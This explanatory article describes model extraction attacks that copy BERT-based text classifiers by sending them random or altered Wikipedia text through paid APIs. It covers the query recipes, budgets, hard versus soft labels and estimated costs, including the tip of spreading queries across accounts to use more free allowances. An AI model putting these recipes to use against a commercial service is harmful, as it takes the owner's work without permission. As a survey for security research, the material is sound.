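# Extracting language model classifiers with random and nonsensical text queries

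## Copying a text classifier through its query interface

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it inputs and training a second model on its outputs. Many companies sell access to text classifiers by the query but keep the parameters private, so outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied such classifiers with queries like "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection". A classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative returned 76.54% negative for this query.

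Krishna and colleagues trained a second model only on a long table of nonsensical strings and the percentages the original sentiment classifier returned for them. The second model labeled real sentences nearly as well as the original did, even though the strings expressed no sentiment, except by accident, and so nobody could say whether the original's answers to them were right.

The classifier behind the interface is called the victim model, and the copy is called the surrogate. Some papers call the copy an "extracted model" or "replica", and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call it a "substitute model". The surrogate's owner can avoid paying to use the victim or to collect labelled data. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, also describe attackers who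 use the copy to find inputs that fool the original, or to work out whether a particular record was in the original's training data.

### BERT and fine-tuning

Every victim model in the 2019 experiments starts from BERT, a neural network that Google researchers published in 2018 for anyone to download. BERT splits text into words and parts of words, drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, and outputs one vector for each piece. Each vector depends on the whole sequence, so "bank" gets a different vector in "river bank" than in "bank loan".

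Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books, with no human labels. They picked 15% of the positions in each sequence at random and trained the network to predict the original word pieces there from the context. They replaced most of those word pieces with a blank, but one in ten with a random word, so BERT saw some random words during this stage, though only as isolated words in real text. They also trained it to predict whether one passage really followed another. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a pretrained encoder.

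To turn the encoder into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of one task. BERT places a marker in front of every input, and the final vector at the marker, $C$, represents the whole input. For $K$ classes, the new layer is a matrix $W$ with $K$ rows, and the class probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$, where softmax turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. In BERT-large, the 24-layer version, $C$ has 1,024 entries, so a two-class task adds 2,048 weights to a network of 340 million. This second stage of training, called fine-tuning, adjusts all the parameters, old and new. Devlin and colleagues estimate that reproducing any result in their paper from the pretrained network takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors.

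Krishna and colleagues write the finished classifier for a task $T$ as a composition of two functions:

$$g_T = f_{T,\phi} \circ f_{\mathrm{bert},\theta}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad g_T(x) = f_{T,\phi}\big(f_{\mathrm{bert},\theta}(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the word sequence, $\theta$ is the encoder's parameters, and $\phi$ is the output layer's parameters. Fine-tuning starts with random values for $\phi$ and with $\theta$ at $\theta^*$, the values Google published. The company adds the change from $\theta^*$, the trained $\phi$, and the labelled data used to produce both. Anyone who wants to copy $g_T$ can also download $\theta^*$.

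### The procedure

The copier writes a program that generates $m$ queries, $x_1, \dots, x_m$, which don't need to make sense. The program sends each query to the victim and stores the answer, which yields a dataset of pairs $(x_i, g_T(x_i))$. The copier then adds a new output layer to the public BERT and fine-tunes the whole model on these pairs. The company did the same with its own data, but the copier uses the victim's answers in place of human labels. The result is the surrogate, $g'_T$.

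How much each answer contains depends on the service. Jagielski and colleagues order the possibilities from the name of the winning class alone, through that name with a confidence score, up to the scores of all classes. The victim's full probability vector is a soft label; its top class alone is a hard label. The difference shows in the quantity that training minimises. For a single query the standard choice is the cross-entropy

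$$-\sum_{k} g_T(x)_k \,\log g'_T(x)_k .$$

For the query about finance and protection, let $q$ be the surrogate's probability for "negative". With the soft label, the loss is $-0.7654 \log q - 0.2346 \log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.7654$, so training moves $q$ towards the victim's probability. With the hard label, the loss is $-\log q$, so training moves $q$ towards 1. A query that the victim rated 51% negative gets the same hard label as one it rated 99% negative.

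The lost information can matter a great deal. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) reports a speech-recognition model that classified 58.9% of test frames correctly after training on a full dataset. When trained on 3% of the data, the same model reached 44.5% with hard labels and 57.0% with soft labels from the full model. Those were real recordings, though. In the 2019 experiments on text, using hard labels instead of soft ones lowered the copy's accuracy very little, at least when the queries were built from Wikipedia.

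The query budget is the number of queries the copier sends, which prices and rate limits restrict. Because training sets differ in size from task to task, Krishna and colleagues express the budget as a multiple of the victim's training set size. A budget of "1x" means as many queries as the victim had training examples, and "0.1x" means a tenth as many.

Training one network on another's outputs is an older idea, usually called distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes how an engineer trains a large network, relabels the original training data with that network's probabilities, and trains a smaller network on the result, perhaps to run on a phone. The engineer owns everything involved, whereas a copier has neither the training data nor, in most cases, a sample from the same source, and must invent the inputs. Krishna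 and Papernot point out in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* that someone distilling a model can also read its confidence in every class and even its internal vectors, while a copier may get only a label. Distillation aims for a smaller network, but the copier's surrogate can be as large as the victim or larger.

### Accuracy and agreement

Two measures of a surrogate's success are accuracy and agreement. Accuracy is the share of real test inputs on which the surrogate's label matches the dataset's true label. Agreement is the share on which it matches the victim's label, whether or not that label is correct. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) makes the same distinction, though that literature calls agreement "fidelity".

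Suppose there are ten test sentences, each either positive or negative, and a victim that mislabels the last two.

| Model | Sentences it gets wrong | Accuracy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 9, 10 | 80% | – |
| Surrogate A | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Surrogate B | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Surrogate C | none | 100% | 80% |

Surrogates A and B are equally accurate, but B disagrees with the victim on the two sentences that B gets wrong and the two that the victim gets wrong. Surrogate C is the most accurate of the classifiers, but it is a worse copy of the victim than A. With two classes and accuracies $a$ and $b$ that add up to at least 1, agreement can lie anywhere from $a + b - 1$ to $1 - |a - b|$. For example, two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on as few as 80% of inputs.

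Someone who wants a free sentiment classifier cares about accuracy and would be happy with surrogate C. But rehearsing an attack requires a surrogate that agrees with the victim, because a weakness in the surrogate is useful only if the victim shares it.

In practice, this kind of copying cannot achieve perfect agreement, even under ideal conditions. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a small classifier of clothing images. They gave the copier the victim's exact training setup, with the same starting values and order of training data, so that only tiny irregularities in graphics-chip arithmetic could vary. Agreement was still only 93.7% on test images and 65.7% on uniformly random inputs. Agreement in the low nineties therefore need not mean that the copier's queries were poor. The result on random inputs is more directly relevant to nonsense queries, since it suggests that a network's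 outputs on noise depend partly on accidents of its training.

### The four tasks

Krishna and colleagues attacked victim models for four standard tasks. In the sentiment task, SST-2, the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. For instance, the made-up sentence "The jokes land and the ending is lovely" is positive. The SST-2 training set has 67,349 examples, so 1x means 67,349 for this task. SST-2 and the next task both belong to *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language-understanding tests.

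In MNLI, the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if a true premise means the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" if it means the hypothesis must be false, and "neutral" otherwise. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) includes the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The official label is "neutral", but one of the four people who checked the pair chose "entailment", so labels can be doubtful even for real text. MNLI has 392,702 training examples, the most of the four tasks.

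In SQuAD, the input is a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and the answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example "What causes precipitation to fall?" with a passage on weather, where the answer is "gravity". BERT needs a different output layer for this task, with two vectors that score every position as a possible start or end of the answer. Scoring uses F1 because two answers can overlap without matching. F1 combines the share of the given answer's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference's words that appear in the given answer, ignoring articles and punctuation. If the given answer is "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", the shares are 1 and one half, for an F1 of 0.67. Agreement on SQuAD is the F1 score with the victim's answer as the reference. The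 victim was trained on 87,599 questions.

BoolQ also pairs a question with a Wikipedia passage, but the answer is "yes" or "no". The questions come from Google searches. One example in *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?", paired with a passage that mentions that the team reached the finals once and lost. Answering "no" takes a small inference. BoolQ is the smallest task, with 9,427 training examples. About 62% of its answers are "yes", so a model can score about 62% by always answering "yes".

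### Why random words looked unpromising

According to Krishna and colleagues, earlier large-scale attacks all needed at least a small amount of coherent data related to the victim model's task. The one previous attempt on text classifiers that they cite, by Pal and others, chose its queries from real Wikipedia sentences. Jagielski and colleagues titled a passage "Learning-based extraction is hard without natural data". Their large attack sent up to 1.3 million ordinary photographs to an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They thought it natural to assume access to such data, because an attacker usually has data that need labels.

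The pessimism arose because training pushes the surrogate to agree with the victim on the queries but does not constrain it on other inputs. With 30,000 word pieces there are about $3.5 \times 10^{89}$ sequences of length twenty, and only a tiny fraction are sentences that anyone would write, so random draws will practically never produce one. Jagielski and colleagues prove that in the worst case a copier needs exponentially many queries. They construct small networks whose output is zero except on a very small part of the input space, which the copier has to find. These networks are contrived for the proof, however, and the theorem is about matching the victim on every possible input, which is far more than someone copying a sentiment classifier wants.

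Earlier results also gave reason to doubt that random text would work, since random noise had mostly failed against deeper image classifiers. More sophisticated attacks on image classifiers search for inputs close to the border between two classes, but this method is hard to apply to text because a word can only be replaced with another word, not changed in small steps like a pixel. Krishna and colleagues tried an equivalent search for text early on, with limited success.

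The researchers still had one reason to expect extraction to work better on text classifiers. A surrogate that starts from BERT learns only its output layer from scratch. The other layers start from the pretrained weights $\theta^*$, which already encode a good deal about English. Pretraining reduces the number of labelled examples a developer needs to train a classifier, and the researchers suspected it would also reduce the number an attacker needs to copy one.

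## The 2019 extraction experiments with random words and Wikipedia text

Krishna and colleagues, who published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, attacked models they had made themselves rather than any company's service. They fine-tuned BERT-large on the public training sets of the four tasks to make the victims, then used only the victims' outputs, as if each model sat behind a paid interface. Because they had built the victims, they knew some things an outsider would not. They knew the size of each victim's training set, so they could match the number of queries to it, and they knew that the victims came from BERT-large, so they started the surrogates from the same network. The costs they give are estimates based on Google's price list, not amounts anyone paid.

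### The two query generators

Both generators take their words from WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. For a RANDOM sentiment query, the program picks the length of a real sentence in the collection and draws that many words uniformly from the 10,000 most frequent ones. One such query was "identifying Prior destroyers Ontario retaining singles", which the victim model rated 80.23% negative. For SQuAD and BoolQ, the program writes paragraph-length strings and draws words from the whole vocabulary in proportion to their frequency, so "the" and "of" appear about as often as in real articles.

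For sentiment, the WIKI generator takes a sentence from the collection and replaces every word outside the 10,000 most common with a random word from that list. A sentence made only of common words stays unchanged, but others end up like "The hamlet was established in Light", which the victim model rated 99.99% positive. For SQuAD and BoolQ, the paragraph is real and the question is a jumble of words from it, such as "What are lists feature prominent". For MNLI, the hypothesis repeats the premise with three words replaced by random ones. The RANDOM generator creates its hypotheses and questions in the same way.

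The WIKI results therefore do not show how well unaltered text would work, a distinction that later papers sometimes leave unclear. For example, *MeaeQ* (2023), a paper on choosing queries when very few are allowed, attributes to Krishna and colleagues a baseline that samples real sentences from WikiText-103.

### Results with one query per training example

In the main comparison, Krishna and colleagues used a budget of 1x. They tested the surrogates on each task's development set, real labelled examples kept out of training.

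| Task | Model | Accuracy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (67,349 queries) | Victim | 93.1% | – |
| | RANDOM surrogate | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| | WIKI surrogate | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI (392,702 queries) | Victim | 85.8% | – |
| | RANDOM surrogate | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| | WIKI surrogate | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD (87,599 queries) | Victim | 90.6 F1 | – |
| | RANDOM surrogate | 79.1 F1 | 78.1 F1 |
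| | WIKI surrogate | 86.1 F1 | 86.6 F1 |

The sentiment copy is the most impressive. The surrogate trained on random words mislabels 9.9% of real sentences, compared with 6.9% for the victim. On MNLI, the surrogate makes two-thirds more errors than the victim, 23.7% compared with 14.2%. The abstract describes a copy that performs "only slightly worse than the victim model", which is fair for sentiment but generous for MNLI. Still, the MNLI surrogate labels 76.3% of pairs correctly without having trained on a single meaningful pair of sentences, while random guessing among the three labels would get a third right on average.

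The SQuAD results depend much more on the kind of query. The surrogate trained on real paragraphs with jumbled questions (WIKI) recovered 95% of the victim's F1, while the one trained on random paragraphs (RANDOM) recovered 87%. The difference is larger for exact matches. The victim's answer matched a reference answer word for word on 83.9% of questions, compared with 77.1% for the WIKI surrogate and 68.5% for the RANDOM surrogate.

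For sentiment, the table also reveals how many of the victim's mistakes the copy repeats. With two classes, two models that are both wrong must give the same label. Let $x$ be the percentage of sentences that both the victim and the RANDOM surrogate get wrong. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$(6.9 - x) + (9.9 - x) = 100 - 92.8,$$

which gives $x = 4.8$. The surrogate repeats about 70% of the victim's mistakes, where independent errors would have produced about 10%. For the WIKI surrogate the same sum gives about 75%.

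Some of that overlap probably doesn't come from copying, because most models built on BERT will make mistakes on an ambiguous sentence. A fair baseline would be a second victim, trained separately on the same real data. Krishna and colleagues report this baseline for SQuAD but not for sentiment. They trained five SQuAD victims that differed only in their random seed, and the victims' agreement with one another on the development set was 90.4 F1. The WIKI surrogate's agreement with its victim was 86.6 F1, and the RANDOM surrogate's was 78.1. So on real questions, models trained independently on the original data agreed with one another more than either copy agreed with its victim.

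### The failure on BoolQ

On BoolQ, training on random-word queries failed to converge on a usable model, and Krishna and colleagues report no RANDOM surrogate for this task at any budget. They suggest that yes-or-no answers may carry too little information for a fairly complex task, and that the victim's answers may have been less useful for training because the victim was weak, at 76.1% accuracy. They did not test either explanation. Having only two labels cannot alone explain the failure, since random-word queries worked well for copying the sentiment victim, which also chooses between two labels.

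WIKI queries did train a BoolQ surrogate, but at 1x it was poor, with 66.8% accuracy and 72.5% agreement. Always answering "yes" gives 62.1% accuracy, which the surrogate beat by 4.7 points and the victim by 14. When Krishna and colleagues sent fifty times as many queries (471,350), accuracy rose to 72.7% and agreement to 84.7%. The surrogate then had about three-quarters of the victim's advantage over always answering "yes".

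The result on random words does not fully extend to BoolQ. Krishna and Papernot left BoolQ out of their later summary for general readers, where they called the copies for the other three tasks "nearly as good as the victim model".

### Smaller and larger budgets

Krishna and colleagues repeated the extraction with budgets from 0.1x to 10x. They also trained BERT-large on fractions of the original data with its true labels, so a nonsense query can be compared with a real labelled example. In the table, the columns marked "real" show results for the models trained on real examples, and the other columns show results for surrogates. The figures are F1 for SQuAD and percentage accuracy for the other tasks.

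| Budget | SST-2 real | SST-2 RANDOM | SST-2 WIKI | MNLI real | MNLI RANDOM | MNLI WIKI | SQuAD real | SQuAD RANDOM | SQuAD WIKI | BoolQ real | BoolQ WIKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 90.4 | 75.9 | 89.6 | 81.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 | 84.1 | 60.6 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
| 0.2x | 92.1 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 86.6 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| 0.5x | 92.5 | 89.0 | 91.7 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 83.8 | 69.9 | 64.7 |
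| 1x | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 76.1 | 66.8 |
| 2x | – | 90.5 | 91.6 | – | 77.5 | 78.9 | – | 81.9 | 87.4 | – | 67.6 |
| 5x | – | 90.4 | 91.2 | – | 78.5 | 79.7 | – | 84.8 | 88.4 | – | 69.8 |
| 10x | – | 90.1 | 91.4 | – | 77.6 | 79.3 | – | 85.8 | 89.4 | – | 70.3 |

At 0.1x, random words do much worse than altered Wikipedia text, by 13.7 points on SST-2, 8.9 on MNLI and 11.8 on SQuAD. The gap narrows quickly on the two classification tasks, to 3.1 points on SST-2 and 1.0 on MNLI by 0.2x, and from 1x onwards it stays between about 1 and 2 points on both. On SQuAD it narrows more slowly, to 7.0 points at 1x and 3.6 at 10x.

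Tests that use only small query budgets will therefore make random words look ineffective. *MeaeQ* includes budgets such as 0.008x, or about 540 sentiment queries, and reports in a footnote that random-word queries did not work well.

Small differences between these figures mean little, because the table gives a single figure for each setting with no spread over repeated runs. Some results even fall as the budget grows, such as the RANDOM surrogate for MNLI, which drops from 78.5% to 77.6% between 5x and 10x queries. Gaps of around a point, such as those between RANDOM and WIKI on the larger sentiment budgets, could be partly luck, although WIKI comes out ahead at every budget.

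More queries do not fully close the gap between surrogate and victim. The RANDOM sentiment surrogate scores 90.1% with either 67,349 or 673,490 queries. On MNLI, the RANDOM and WIKI surrogates both level off below 80%, about six points short of the victim. Only the SQuAD surrogates are still improving clearly at 10x the queries, reaching 85.8 F1 with RANDOM and 89.4 with WIKI, close to the victim's 90.6.

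BERT-large scores 90.4% on SST-2 when trained on 6,735 real labelled sentences, a tenth of the training set. Random-word queries pass that score between 1x and 2x, so matching it takes 10 to 20 of them per real example, compared with 1 to 2 WIKI queries. On SQuAD, matching a tenth of the real data takes 20 to 50 random-word queries per real example, or 5 to 10 WIKI queries. On MNLI, neither kind of query matches a tenth of the real data at any number of queries in the table. Training on 39,270 real pairs gives 81.9%, while 3.9 million artificial pairs give less than 80%.

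This comparison changes both the inputs and the source of the labels, since the real examples used the datasets' own labels and the queries used the victim model's answers. It still shows that someone who already has a few thousand labelled examples may gain little by copying a classifier with random words. The method makes more sense for someone who has no labels and can buy answers cheaply.

### Hard labels

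In the results so far, the classifiers returned their full probability vectors. Many services might return less, so Krishna and colleagues repeated the WIKI runs at 1x with classifiers that returned only the top class. Accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on SST-2, from 77.8% to 77.1% on MNLI, and from 66.8% to 66.0% on BoolQ. Agreement fell by 0.7 points on SST-2 and 1.3 on MNLI, but rose by 0.5 on BoolQ. The researchers concluded that a company cannot protect its classifier by hiding the probabilities.

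The small loss makes sense if the victim is nearly certain about most WIKI queries, since a soft label of 99.9% trains the surrogate in almost the same way as a hard label. The paper prints six WIKI sentiment queries with their answers, and four of those answers have a probability above 98%, compared with two of the six for RANDOM queries. This tiny sample suggests that hard labels could discard more information when the queries are random words, a case that Krishna and colleagues did not report.

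Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce (2020) tested that case in *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*. They sent about 392,000 random-word pairs to an MNLI classifier and kept only its hard labels. The victim and surrogate both started from RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT with an improved pretraining recipe. The victim scored 90.6% and the surrogate 84.3%, so the surrogate made two-thirds more errors. The RANDOM surrogate that Krishna and colleagues trained on soft labels had the same proportional increase over its own victim. The Salesforce result shows that random words can be used to copy a three-class model without any probabilities, but the two experiments used different encoders, so comparing them does not isolate the loss from hard labels.

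Hard labels may matter more when queries are few. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied four BERT classifiers by querying them with real product reviews and news text. Restricting the victims to hard labels lowered the accuracy of three copies by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The fourth copy, which classifies blog posts by topic, lost 2.6 points and was trained with the fewest queries, 7,098. The speech-recognition experiment described earlier is consistent with this. Krishna and colleagues tested hard labels only at 1x, so their small losses may not hold at 0.1x.

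### Agreement on new nonsense

The SQuAD surrogates agreed with the victim more on real questions than on new queries like those they were trained on, although machine-learning models usually do best on inputs that resemble their training data. Krishna and colleagues generated the new queries with the same two programs and compared the answers of victim and surrogate. The WIKI surrogate's agreement with the victim was 59.2 F1 on new WIKI queries and 86.6 on real questions. The RANDOM surrogate's agreement was 50.5 F1 on new random-word queries and 78.1 on real questions, even though it had never trained on a real question.

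The surrogates closely fit the queries they trained on. While testing a way for companies to detect stolen models, Krishna and colleagues checked a WIKI surrogate on about 90 of its own SQuAD training queries, and its answers matched the victim's at 96.7 F1. This close fit did not allow the surrogate to predict the victim's answers to new jumbled questions.

Most real questions have a right answer, so the victim and surrogate agree whenever both give it, even if they compute it differently. A jumbled question has no right answer, so the victim's output depends on peculiarities of its training, which the surrogate must reproduce to agree. High agreement on real text and low agreement on nonsense are what one would expect from a surrogate that has learned the task but computes a different function. Krishna and colleagues likewise interpret the low scores as poor functional equivalence.

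The surrogate appears to have picked up something specific to its victim despite the low scores. The five victims trained from different seeds agreed with one another at only 53.0 F1 on WIKI queries and 41.2 on RANDOM ones. Each surrogate agreed with its victim on these nonsensical queries more than a second victim typically would, by about 6 points for WIKI and 9 for RANDOM. On real questions, a second victim typically agreed more closely than the surrogate did.

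The mismatch between the copy and the victim model on gibberish doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants free answers to real questions, but it makes the copy unreliable for predicting how the victim behaves on strange inputs.

### What the queries cost

Google's language service charges by the unit, which is a text of up to 1,000 characters; longer texts count as several units. An archived copy of Google Cloud's *Pricing* from May 2019 lists sentiment analysis as free for the first 5,000 units in a month and $1.00 per thousand after that, up to a million units. No SST-2 query is likely to exceed 1,000 characters, so the bill for 67,349 queries is

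$$(67{,}349 - 5{,}000) \times \frac{\$1.00}{1{,}000} = \$62.35,$$

which is the figure that Krishna and colleagues give. Spread over all the queries, free ones included, the price is about 93 cents per thousand.

Google did not sell models for the other three tasks, so Krishna and colleagues applied its rates for sentiment and entity analysis, which were identical to each other. They argue this is reasonable because every victim model is BERT-large with one added layer and needs similar computation for inputs of similar length. The billed units in the table below follow from their cost figures and Google's rates.

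| Attack | Queries | Billed units, including free ones | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 1x | 67,349 | 67,350 | $62.35 |
| MNLI, 1x | 392,702 | 392,820 | $387.82 |
| SQuAD, 1x | 87,599 | 120,010 | $115.01 |
| BoolQ, 1x | 9,427 | 10,420 | $5.42 |
| BoolQ, 50x | 471,350 | 521,050 | $516.05 |

A SQuAD query costs more than a sentiment query because many SQuAD paragraphs run past 1,000 characters. Krishna and colleagues counted characters in the original datasets rather than in the artificial queries, so the cost figures for tasks with long passages are approximate.

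They say their most expensive attack, the BoolQ run with fifty times the data, cost around $500. An abstract titled *Thieves of Sesame Street* on Google Research's website gives a budget of less than $400, which would cover every other attack in the table. Neither figure includes the largest runs in the earlier comparison. Even though Google halved the rate after the first million units, the 10x run on MNLI would have cost about $2,460 if billed in one month, and the 10x run on SQuAD about $1,100.

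Prices for this kind of service have hardly changed. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing*, as of August 2026, lists the same free allowance and the same price of $1.00 per thousand units for sentiment analysis, so the 67,349 queries would still cost $62.35. Google's content classifier, which sorts texts by topic, has a larger free allowance of 30,000 units and then costs $2.00 per thousand, so the same queries would cost $74.70.

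Amazon is cheaper for short texts. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend* page lists a price of $0.0001 per 100 characters, with a minimum charge of 300 characters per request. If every query stays within 300 characters, the same attack costs $20.20 before any free allowance. Running a classifier that a customer has trained on its own data costs five times as much, or $101.02 for the same queries. Such classifiers are closer to the fine-tuned victim models in the experiments, but Amazon bills the classifier's owner, who would set a separate price for outsiders.

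Natural text costs the same to send as random text. He et al. estimated that each of their four attacks, with budgets of 7,098 to 520,000 queries, would cost between $7.10 and $520 at Google's prices and up to $1,560 at IBM's.

All these costs cover only the queries, not the computing time to train the surrogate. They could also overstate what a determined copier would pay. Krishna and colleagues point out that a copier can spread queries over several accounts to use more of the free allowances, and that the public can query many models for free through ordinary web pages. They advise readers to focus more on the fact that the costs are generally low than on the exact amounts.

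## Which features of a nonsense query matter

Queries of the same length cost the same to send, so someone copying a model on a fixed budget needs to know which kind of nonsense trains the best surrogate. In an appendix, Krishna and colleagues compare 25 ways of generating queries, 15 for MNLI and 10 for SQuAD. The surrogates' scores span 26 points on MNLI and 33 on SQuAD. The successful queries have random content arranged in a non-random structure.

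### The recipes

A sentiment query is just a string of common words. For tasks with two inputs, Krishna and colleagues found that random words or Wikipedia text were "insufficient by themselves", so they added rules for making the second input from the first.

For MNLI, the program builds the premise like a sentiment query. It then makes the hypothesis through three successive word replacements in the premise, each at a random position. One premise was "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come". The program replaced "fights" with "released,", "State" with "HMS" and "known," with "males", and the victim model gave the resulting pair a 99.89% probability of contradiction. The program can pick the same position more than once. With a nine-word premise, it picks three different positions about 69% of the time, and some of the pairs printed in the paper differ in only two words.

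To write a SQuAD question, the program picks 5 to 15 random words from the paragraph, puts one of 22 starter words in front, such as "Who", "When" or "According", and adds a question mark. From a real paragraph about the First World War that contained the phrase "the proximity of Ottoman forces", the program produced the question "For The proximity to the from untenable more?" The victim model answered "Ottoman forces", the words that follow "proximity of" in the paragraph.

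BoolQ questions start with words like "is", "does" or "was" and have no question mark, because the real BoolQ questions have none.

### Pairing premise and hypothesis

The MNLI comparison separates the choice of words from how the program pairs them. The table gives each surrogate's accuracy on real MNLI pairs. In one column the query premises are random words from MNLI's vocabulary, and in the other they are real Wikipedia sentences.

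| Hypothesis | Premise of random MNLI words | Premise from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the premise | 54.64% | 52.03% |
| The premise in shuffled order | 66.56% | 56.11% |
| The premise with 1 word replaced | 76.69% | 72.81% |
| The premise with 2 words replaced | 76.95% | 74.58% |
| The premise with 3 words replaced | 78.13% | 76.03% |
| The premise with 4 words replaced | 77.74% | 76.53% |

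When the program drew the premise and hypothesis independently from the MNLI vocabulary, the surrogate reached 54.64% accuracy. Using a copy of the premise with three words replaced as the hypothesis raised this to 78.13%, although the words came from the same list and the pairs made no more sense. Replacing just one word gave 76.69%, so the number of replacements hardly matters.

Pairs of unrelated Wikipedia sentences trained the worst surrogate in the comparison, at 52.03%, even though each sentence was grammatical and meaningful. A well-constructed nonsense pair can therefore be a much better query than a poorly matched pair of natural sentences. The comparison does not show that nonsense is better than natural text in general, because its only naturally related pairs are MNLI's own.

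The choice of words, by contrast, changed accuracy by only a few points. With three replaced words, random premises drawn from the whole WikiText-103 vocabulary gave 74.59%, while premises drawn from the 10,000 most frequent words, as in the RANDOM recipe, gave 76.26%. Replacing rare words with common ones in Wikipedia sentences raised accuracy from 76.03% to 77.80%, even though it made the sentences less grammatical. Gaps this small could be partly due to chance, but common words gave higher accuracy with both kinds of premise.

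### Label balance

Krishna and colleagues attribute the MNLI results to the labels the victim returns. When the premise and hypothesis share too few words, the victim almost always predicts "neutral" or "contradiction". When the hypothesis is a shuffled premise, it generally predicts "entailment". When the hypothesis is the premise with three or four words replaced, the predictions tend to be balanced across the labels. The WIKI pairs printed in the paper include all three labels, each predicted with a probability above 98%.

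An unbalanced set of answers leaves the surrogate with too few examples of some labels. Real MNLI pairs divide about equally among the three labels, so a surrogate that never predicts "entailment" can get at most about two-thirds of them right. Both surrogates trained on independent pairs scored below that.

The victim's tendency to answer "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis share words comes at least partly from its training data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. They found 2,158 that support the rule "complete overlap means entailment" and 261 that contradict it. They then wrote test pairs on which the rule fails, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" with "The lawyer visited the doctors". BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, labelled most of these pairs "entailment" and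 got none right when the pairs swapped subject and object. A hypothesis made by shuffling the premise also uses only the premise's words, so one would expect the victim to answer "entailment".

Other experiments show how little these classifiers depend on word order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each MNLI test pair in 100 different ways and tested RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on MNLI, on the results. For 98.7% of the pairs, the model labelled at least one shuffled version correctly, whereas it labelled only 90.6% of the original pairs correctly. One success in 100 attempts is a lenient standard when there are only three labels, but the model's probabilities on shuffled text were also far from uniform, so it was not simply guessing. Older kinds of network with no language-model pretraining behaved similarly.

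If the victim's answer depends mainly on which words the two sentences share and which differ, an ungrammatical pair can still produce an informative answer. In a lightly perturbed pair, most words match and the label depends on the few that do not. A surrogate trained on hundreds of thousands of such pairs can learn which replacements lead the victim to predict contradiction and which do not. This is the most plausible explanation of the MNLI results, but it goes beyond what Krishna and colleagues measured.

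The paper describes the label balance only in words, without counts, and overlap alone does not explain one of its results. A shuffled premise overlaps completely with the original wherever the words come from, yet the surrogate reached 66.56% with random words and only 56.11% with Wikipedia sentences. Both scores are also well above the roughly one-third that a surrogate would get by always answering "entailment". Soft labels may explain part of this, because the victim's probabilities can vary from pair to pair even when its top answer stays the same. With hard labels, an unbalanced recipe might do considerably worse.

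Shuffling also differs from word replacement in two ways, since it changes the word order and keeps the same words. Krishna and colleagues did not include an exact copy of the premise as the hypothesis, which would have helped to separate these effects.

### Frequency, question words and real paragraphs

Every SQuAD recipe in the comparison takes the question's words from the paragraph. The recipes differ in how the program makes the paragraph and in whether the question has a starter word and a question mark. The table gives F1 on real questions.

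| Paragraph | Jumbled words only | With starter word and question mark |
|---|---|---|
| Words drawn uniformly, SQuAD lengths | 52.80 | 72.63 |
| Words drawn by frequency, SQuAD lengths | 70.68 | 80.72 |
| Words drawn by frequency, Wikipedia lengths | 71.01 | 79.14 (RANDOM) |
| Real Wikipedia paragraphs | 81.71 | 86.06 (WIKI) |

The least structured queries gave 52.80 F1. Drawing the words by frequency raised this by 17.9 points, and adding the starter word and question mark raised it by 19.8. Both changes together raised it by 27.9 points, less than the sum of the separate gains, so they partly substitute for each other. Similarly, replacing frequency-drawn paragraphs with real ones of similar length added 10.7 points when the questions had no starter word, but 6.9 when they did.

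Word frequency probably matters because uniform sampling gives "the" the same chance as a surname that appears only a few times in the collection. The resulting paragraphs consist mostly of rare words, with few of the connecting words that fill real passages. The MNLI recipe also samples uniformly, but it avoids much of this problem by drawing only from the 10,000 most frequent words.

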